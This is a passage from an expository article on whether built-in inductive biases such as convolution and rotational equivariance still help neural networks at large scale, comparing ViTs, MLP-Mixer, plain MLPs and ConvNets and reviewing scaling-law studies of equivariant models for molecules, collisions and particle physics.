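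With less built-in structure than a ViT, Mixer did worse on small datasets. When Tolstikhin and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, the base Mixer scored 76.4% and a ViT of the same class 79.7%. The two fitted the training images about equally well, so Mixer's lower score was due to overfitting. After pre-training on JFT-300M, the largest versions were much closer. The table gives their ImageNet accuracy and pre-training compute, in days on one core of a TPU-v3, a Google AI chip.

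| Network | How it combines information across the image | ImageNet accuracy | TPU-v3 core-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F4+ | Convolution | 89.2% | 1,860 |
| ViT-H/14 | Self-attention | 88.55% | 2,300 |
| Mixer-H/14 | MLP across patches | 87.94% | 1,010 |
| BiT ResNet-152x4 | Convolution | 87.54% | 9,900 |

NFNet-F4+, a newer convolutional network, had the highest accuracy of the four models and took less compute to train than the ViT. Convolution seems to have lost to both of its replacements only if we leave out NFNet-F4+ and compare the bottom three rows. The ResNet took an enormous amount of compute partly because of how its developers trained it. Tolstikhin and colleagues note that another large ResNet, trained with a faster method, was only slightly less accurate and took much less compute, 1,780 core-days.

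The Mixer team tested the model's remaining assumptions by scrambling the training images. They first shuffled the patches, and the pixels inside each patch, in the same way for all images. Mixer learned exactly as well, since its weights could adapt to any fixed order, while the ResNet's accuracy fell sharply. They then applied one fixed shuffle to all the pixels, so that each patch contained pixels from all over the picture. Mixer's accuracy dropped by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%, whereas a plain MLP would have lost nothing. Mixer therefore depends heavily on the assumption that neighboring pixels belong together, which comes from dividing the image into patches.

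### Plain MLPs

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, also removed the patches. They shrank each picture to 64×64 pixels, flattened it into 12,288 numbers and fed these to an MLP. Its layers had some modern additions to stabilize training, but nothing specific to images.

Trained on ImageNet alone, the best MLP tested reached 31.7% accuracy, against 69.7% for a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The ResNet used full-resolution images, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points. On CIFAR-10, the MLP scored 75.4% and the ResNet 93.2%.

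Pre-training helped a great deal. After 800 passes through about 12 million labeled images, a larger MLP scored 94.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the ResNet-18 without pre-training. On ImageNet it reached only 43.3%. Bachmann and colleagues suspected that the MLP had trouble with objects away from the center of the picture, which are more common in ImageNet than in CIFAR-10. When they averaged its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image, the score rose to 51.5%. This suggests that even 12 million images had not fully taught the network to recognize objects regardless of their position, an ability Brooks said designers should build in.

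Data augmentation during pre-training, including random crops and mirror images, had also helped the network a lot in learning this. When Bachmann and colleagues turned augmentation off, a smaller MLP's score on CIFAR-10 after pre-training fell from 91.5% to 69.9%, below the 75.4% of an MLP trained with augmentation on only CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images. They call augmentation an indirect inductive bias, and found that it led the network to learn more localized features.

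*Scaling MLPs: A Tale of Inductive Bias* concludes that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. Its results do show large improvements with scale, but much of the gain came from data augmentation, which relies on a person's knowledge of which changes to an image leave its label intact. The paper also found that an MLP makes the best use of extra computation when most of it goes to more examples. It estimates that with 100 times the computation, the network should be about 5 times larger and the dataset about 20 times larger, whereas Transformers do best when both grow about tenfold.

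All of these experiments ran on a single graphics card, so they can't show whether a plain MLP would eventually catch up. Bachmann and colleagues expected that catching up would take billions of labeled images. So Brooks's forecast could still be right for a network with no image-specific structure.

### Better convolutional networks

By 2023 many researchers believed that convolution was best for small datasets and ViTs for very large ones. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) argued that there was surprisingly little evidence for this. Many papers had compared ViTs with the original ResNets, and the strongest ViTs had used far more computation than any convolutional network.

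"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" reports results for a series of NFNets pre-trained on JFT-4B, a collection of about 4 billion labeled images. The largest took about 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4 chips and scored 90.3% on ImageNet, or 90.4% with extra augmentation during fine-tuning. The paper also estimates how many core-hours published ViTs would have taken on the same chips: 120,000 for one that scored 90.2%, 130,000 for another that scored 90.3%, and 280,000 for the best, which scored 90.45%.

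The comparison isn't perfectly even. The ViTs had trained on a slightly smaller collection of 3 billion images, and Smith and colleagues say that NFNets were optimized for TPU-v4 and do less well on other hardware. With every score near 90%, ImageNet may be too easy to separate such models. Still, the result undermines one explanation of the 2020 findings, that convolution itself limits what a network can learn. The ResNets in those tests stopped improving sooner as the data grew, but the NFNets' error fell steadily as computation increased more than a hundredfold. The best earlier NFNet without extra data had scored 86.8%, so convolutional networks gained from scale too.

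Smith and colleagues say that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", although their paper defends a built-in prior. They reason that two very different designs reached the same accuracy for the same computation, so computation and data matter most and the choice between sensible designs matters little. This supports Sutton's claim about what drives progress but goes against his claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back, because the convolutional networks hadn't fallen behind. Their definition of "sensibly designed" is also very loose, requiring only that a model be expressive enough and that its training be stable. The plain MLPs seem to meet both conditions, yet did far worse than a ResNet on ImageNet.

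ViTs meanwhile became much better on small datasets. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how Touvron and colleagues trained a ViT called DeiT without a huge dataset, partly by training it on the outputs of a trained convolutional network. A ViT trained this way indirectly gets some of the benefit of convolution. The paper also notes that ResNets trained with modern methods caught up with the early ViTs.

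In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) more recently compared networks trained only on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, and DeiT-III, a later version of DeiT, both score 83.8% at the base size with similar computation per image. ViT-5, their own updated Transformer, scores 84.2%. At the large size and higher resolution, it scores 86.0% to ConvNeXt's 85.5%, but uses almost twice the computation per image. In 2020, ViTs clearly trailed convolutional networks on this dataset, so better training methods closed a gap that had seemed to require tens of millions more images.

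### Image models in 2025 and 2026

Most leading general-purpose image models now use ViTs. Wang and colleagues say that SigLIP 2, which learns from images paired with text, and Qwen3-VL, which handles both images and language, use essentially the original ViT design. Transformers also generate images. In November 2026, *PoseBench* described large-scale visual pre-training as training ViTs for different objectives.

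One practical advantage of ViTs, according to Smith and colleagues, is that developers can use similar components for images, text and other kinds of data. The wide use of ViTs therefore doesn't prove that they learn better than convolutional networks from the same data and computation.

The ViTs of 2025 have also regained some built-in structure. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the largest ViT of 2020. The model adjusts the attention between two patches according to their relative position, instead of using learned position embeddings, so the adjustment is the same wherever the pair sits in the image. This resembles the weight sharing in convolution, but the network can still attend to distant patches. Wang and colleagues found that removing a similar component from ViT-5 lowered its accuracy by about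 0.2 points on average.

DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion unlabeled images, but its developers chose the data carefully. They started with around 17 billion Instagram pictures, used automatic methods to select a balanced subset, and added images similar to those in datasets they considered useful. In a shorter trial run, a model trained on the selected data scored 87.0% on a test of recognizing plant and animal species, compared with 70.1% for one trained on the raw pool. Brooks would see this selection as human judgment moved from the network into the data.

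Scale also caused a problem. As training continued, the model kept improving at labeling whole images but got worse at segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to each object). Its patch vectors were losing their connection to particular places in the image. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with an extra training objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. They also trained smaller models, including some ConvNeXts, to imitate the large one.

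Convolution still has an advantage in some tasks that depend on precise location. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a convolutional network and a ViT on 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans. Across 34 segmentation datasets, the convolutional network had the best average performance of all the models they tested. None of the earlier pre-trained models beat nnU-Net, an established segmentation system that trains from scratch on each dataset. The ViT was better at retrieving similar scans and writing reports. It also had the best average rank at classification, though its lead over the next models was within the margin of error. Harsy and colleagues compared design choices at equal computation during development, and concluded that pre-training strengthens the differences between the two designs. But 2.1 million scans is small compared with photograph collections,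 and in 2020 convolution was still ahead at 9 million images.

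## Whether exact symmetries are still worth building in at large scale

Most of the image experiments compared networks at only a few sizes. Such comparisons show which design did better at those sizes, but not whether it would still do better with a thousand times more compute. To find out, researchers train each design with many different amounts of compute and fit a curve to the results.

### Three ways a prior can change the curve

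A network's error L often falls as a power of the compute C spent on training it:

L = F · C^(−γ).

On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. F sets its height, and the *scaling exponent* γ sets how steeply it falls.

A built-in prior can lower F without changing γ. The constrained model then has the same proportional advantage at every compute budget. Matching even a modest advantage can take much more compute, because γ is usually small. If γ is 0.25, a model with twice the error of its rival needs 2^(1/0.25) = 16 times the compute to reach the rival's error.

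A prior can also raise γ, which makes the advantage grow with scale. Or it can lower both F and γ, so that the model starts ahead and later falls behind, as Sutton's essay would predict. The less constrained model, u, then overtakes the constrained one, b, at

C* = (F_u/F_b)^(1/(γ_u − γ_b)).

This crossing point is very sensitive to the exponents. If F_u is three times F_b and the exponents are 0.30 and 0.20, the curves cross at 3^10, or about 59,000 units of compute. If the exponents are 0.25 and 0.20, they cross at 3^20, or about 3.5 billion units.

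### Why physics is a good test

The regularities of photographs are only approximate, but physics has exact ones. If we rotate a molecule, its energy stays the same and the force on every atom rotates with it. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) explain in their tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* that this is because the choice of coordinate axes is arbitrary and cannot affect what happens.

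Ordinary networks do not respect this rotational symmetry. Many of them use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged, but if we first rotate the vector 180 degrees to (−1, −1), the output is (0, 0) instead of (−1, −1). The network therefore has to learn from examples how its outputs should rotate when its inputs do.

Exact symmetries are the most favorable case for a built-in prior. If they stop being useful at scale, approximate symmetries probably will too, but evidence that they remain useful would be weaker support for building in priors for images or language.

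### Molecular models that dropped the symmetry

Some prominent molecular models do without built-in exact symmetry. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to, leaves out rotation and translation symmetry to simplify the design. Its developers reported that the network did not need it. MCF, a 2023 model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes a small molecule can take, uses a general-purpose network. Lippmann and Hamprecht count the MCF paper among the works suggesting that exact symmetries may make models scale worse as data grows, which would be the case where a prior lowers γ.

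Several of MCF's developers later built the protein model SimpleFold at Apple (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It is a Transformer that starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step into a folded protein. The developers rotated the training structures at random so that the network could learn rotational symmetry. They also dropped other specialized parts of earlier models, including a search for related proteins and a separate representation of every pair of amino acids.

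SimpleFold improved with scale. Its average TM-score on 70 difficult proteins from the CASP14 competition rose from 0.611 with 100 million weights to 0.720 with 3 billion. TM-score measures how well the overall shape matches and has a maximum of 1. On the same proteins, ESMFold, an earlier specialized model, scored 0.701, and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.845. The scores were closer on an easier test, at 0.837 for SimpleFold, 0.853 for ESMFold and 0.863 for AlphaFold 2.

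These results show that a protein model can work well without built-in rotational symmetry, but we can't use them to measure how much the symmetry helps, because SimpleFold dropped several features at once. It also learned indirectly from models that had those features. Only about 160,000 of the roughly 9 million structures used to train its largest version came from experiments, and the rest were predictions from databases built with AlphaFold and ESMFold. The image model DeiT similarly learned from the outputs of a convolutional network.

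Protein folding may also be an unusually easy task for a model without built-in symmetry. The input is a sequence of amino acids, which has no orientation, and the scoring procedure aligns the predicted and true structures before comparing them. A model that predicts forces, by contrast, has to get their directions right.

### A test with colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* They simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. A network received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next. The direction of gravity was part of the input and rotated with the scene, so the symmetry was exact.

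The team compared a standard Transformer with a similar one that was equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. Even the standard network had some built-in knowledge, because both designs moved each object as a rigid whole. Early trials had shown that this improved accuracy substantially.

With practically unlimited data and budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs, the best results followed these curves:

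standard: L = 1.03 · C^(−0.268)

equivariant: L = 0.14 · C^(−0.236)

The equivariant model had about half the error at every budget. If extrapolated, the fitted curves would cross near 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. But the 95% confidence intervals for the exponents, 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, overlap almost completely, so the curves may never cross. Brehmer and colleagues interpret the result as a roughly constant advantage for the equivariant model.

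A second experiment fixed compute at 10^18 FLOPs and reduced the number of distinct training examples, which widened the equivariant model's lead. However, when the data was augmented with new random rotations and other symmetry transformations on each pass, the standard Transformer did just as well as the equivariant one, provided it made thousands of passes. When there was enough data that training needed only one pass, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model still did better for the same compute.

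That advantage may be smaller in practice. The experiment counted nominal FLOPs, which come from a formula and don't reflect how efficiently a program uses its hardware. Two models with the same nominal count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, and the equivariant program used the hardware particularly inefficiently. At its fitted exponent, the standard Transformer needs about 13 times more compute to halve its error, so a tenfold difference in speed would cancel most of the equivariant model's lead. Brehmer and colleagues used nominal FLOPs because engineers can improve slow programs.

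### Forces between atoms

A year later, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) reported a much larger effect in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They studied networks that predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. Chemists use these networks in place of density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical calculation that is too slow for long simulations or large systems.

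The training set contained 34 million molecules, and each network went through it once. All four designs were *message-passing networks*, in which every atom repeatedly collects information from nearby atoms and updates its own list of numbers. They differ in how they represent geometry:

- The plain network, MPNN, feeds the direction and distance of each neighbor into an ordinary MLP, with no rotational constraint.
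- MC-EGNN computes its messages from distances, which do not change when the molecule rotates. It also gives each atom a set of vectors that rotate with the molecule.
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, including the twist angle defined by four atoms.
- eSEN uses *higher-order tensors*, which describe how an atom's surroundings vary with direction in more detail than a single vector can, and which also rotate in a fixed way.

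For each design, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh took the lowest error that a model of any size reached at each compute budget, then fitted a power law to these points. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents γ, since halving the error takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute.

| Network | F (with C in units of 10^15 FLOPs) | Compute exponent γ | Extra compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
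| MPNN | 0.928 | 0.142 | about 130 times |
| MC-EGNN | 0.775 | 0.173 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.488 | 0.255 | about 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.703 | 0.403 | about 5.6 times |

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of MPNN's error to eSEN's by about 1.8. GemNet-OC has the lowest F, but on the fitted curves eSEN overtakes it at only about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOPs. The exponents also rose from the plain network to the higher-order one when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time in GPU-hours, so less efficient use of hardware does not explain the result, although it might explain the result of the collision experiment.

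They also fitted the effects of data and model size separately. When data was the limit, the error fell with an exponent of 0.31 for MPNN and 0.75 for eSEN. When model size was the limit, the exponents were 0.28 and 0.82. In the collision experiment, equivariance had raised the data exponent and lowered the model-size exponent, which is why the compute exponent barely changed.

Training the plain network to learn the symmetry did not improve its exponent. In one experiment, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on only 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the plain network eventually overfitted and its error stopped following the power law. Random rotations restored the power law, with γ again about 0.14, but eSEN's lead kept growing. In another experiment, they added a penalty for wrong answers on five rotated copies of each molecule. Each training step then took about six times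 as much compute, and the compute exponent did not change.

### How much of the gain comes from symmetry

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should build symmetries into a model rather than rely on training to produce them, especially at large scale. Their results contradict Sutton's prediction for this task, at least over the range they tested. But symmetry alone can't explain all the variation in the exponents. MC-EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all build in rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Raising the maximum order of eSEN's tensors from 2 to 4 also increased its exponent, although every version has the same symmetry.

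Comparing MPNN with MC-EGNN comes closest to isolating the effect of symmetry, since both build each message from just two atoms. The difference between them accounts for a rise from 0.142 to 0.173. The rest of the rise seems to come from a richer description of angles and directions. That description is still built-in knowledge of geometry, so it supports designing models for the problem, but it is weaker evidence for symmetry itself.

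A theoretical argument also suggests that symmetry alone should have a small effect. In one standard account, the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of independent quantities that describe an input. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) applies this account to molecules. Rotations and translations in three dimensions account for six such quantities, so removing them from a description with d quantities should raise the exponent by a fraction 6/(d − 6). Molecules in the force experiment have about 27 atoms on average, or 81 coordinates, which gives a gain of 8%. About half of that comes from translations, which all four networks already handle. But the measured exponent for model size rose by 39% from MPNN to MC-EGNN and nearly tripled from MPNN to eSEN. Either the theory is incomplete or the networks differ in other important ways, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh call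 for a better theory.

The choice of unconstrained model matters too. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain Transformers because their training became unstable at larger sizes, yet SimpleFold and the standard model in the collision experiment are Transformers. The plain message-passing network may be a poor design to scale, since it got worse with added layers while the constrained networks kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers. The models also had to fit on one GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, so the experiment cannot show whether the steeper curves continue at industrial scale.

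### Choosing a fair comparison

*How to scale your HEP ML models*, a guide by particle physicists, proposes a stricter procedure for such comparisons. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) recommends fixing one budget for all the designs and then finding the best model size, amount of data, shape, batch size and learning rate for each design separately. In formal terms, for each family of networks A, the researcher finds

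min L_A(N, D, shape, b, η), subject to Q_A ≤ Q_max,

where N is the model size, D the amount of data, b the batch size, η the learning rate and Q the resource in short supply. The family with the lowest result wins.

Tuning matters because the best batch size and learning rate change with the length of training. If researchers tune them only at small scale, a design can appear to scale badly just because those settings don't suit larger runs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh adjusted the learning rate for wider networks but kept each design's batch size fixed. They tuned three of the designs at about a million weights and took eSEN's settings from earlier papers. Brehmer's team used one batch size throughout.

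According to the guide, the winner may also depend on whether the resource Q is FLOPs, GPU-hours, energy or the number of different training examples. For example, an equivariant network could do better than a standard one when data is scarce, but worse when GPU time is limited. The task can also change the result. In a comparison the guide cites, equivariant Transformers beat standard ones on two datasets of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. There was little or no difference on a third dataset, where the task was to identify the type of particle that started the jet.

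Even with one design and one task, the exponent depends on how the training data are chosen. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (Keane, Onwuli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three networks that predict energies and forces in materials. One used invariant quantities, one was equivariant and one had no rotational constraint. The team selected training sets of 10,000 to 640,000 structures in ten ways, such as at random or by balancing the chemical elements. Within each design, the selection method changed the data exponent by a factor of 1.6 to 2, compared with a factor of 1.6 for the step from MPNN to GemNet-OC in the molecular experiment.

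The equivariant network usually beat the invariant one, but it did worse with 10,000 structures under two of the ten methods. This does not overturn Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's ranking, because their networks all learned from the same molecules. But an exponent such as 0.403 depends on the data and test as well as the network, so engineers shouldn't expect the same number elsewhere.

### Rotations missing from the training data

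All of these curves show average error on a test set, usually one that resembles the training data. Exact equivariance also guarantees that the error on any given input stays the same when the input is rotated, even to orientations absent from the training data. If the model's prediction is p and the true answer is y, rotating the input by R changes them to Rp and Ry, and ‖Rp − Ry‖ = ‖p − y‖ because rotation preserves distances.

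Hongbo Wang (2026) compared an equivariant network with a larger ordinary one on a laptop in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*. Both networks learned to predict how a scene would change from a limited range of orientations. On other orientations, the equivariant network's error stayed the same, while the ordinary network's rose to about 13 times its original level in a two-dimensional task and 17 times in a three-dimensional one. When Wang augmented the ordinary network's training data with rotations from the whole range, the increase shrank to between 6% and 46%.

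The guarantee does not ensure a low error. Wang's equivariant network had no advantage on the orientations used in training, and in the three-dimensional task its squared error was still 43% of the error from predicting no change at all. A developer who can rotate the training data freely also gets most of the benefit without a special architecture. Exact symmetry is most useful when small errors can build up, as in a long simulation.

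*Canonicalization* can also make an ordinary network exactly equivariant. As Lippmann and Hamprecht describe it, a program rotates each input into a standard pose, runs the network and rotates the answer back. This avoids the slow operations and difficult tuning of many equivariant designs. But nearly symmetrical objects have no obvious standard pose. Moving a tiny dent on a sphere can turn the chosen pose by a large angle, so the prediction may change abruptly.

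Lippmann and Hamprecht report that networks with a version of this method improved faster as data grew, while augmentation sometimes gave better accuracy on small datasets. In the early Vision Transformer results, by contrast, the built-in prior helped most when data was scarce. Lippmann and Hamprecht think the evidence is too mixed to say that designers should always or never enforce equivariance.

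A built-in symmetry can also be wrong. Adly (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, using tiny networks that classified points in a flower-shaped pattern with n identical petals. One network averaged its answers over the n rotations that leave the pattern unchanged, and another averaged over the same number of rotations by the wrong angle. The study's clearest result was that the second network needed more data than a network with no built-in symmetry. In theory, the correct symmetry should divide the data needed by n, but Adly's estimate of the saving was too uncertain to confirm this.

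Adly also found that an augmented network exactly matched the equivariant one if it averaged its answers over all n rotations at test time. This is as expected, because it had averaged over the same rotations during training, which made the two procedures the same calculation. Averaging over every rotation is easy when there are only a few, but a molecule can rotate in infinitely many ways, so averaging over a sample of them gives only approximate symmetry. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried test-time averaging on their plain network, it lowered F but left γ unchanged, and the benefit soon leveled off as they added more rotations.
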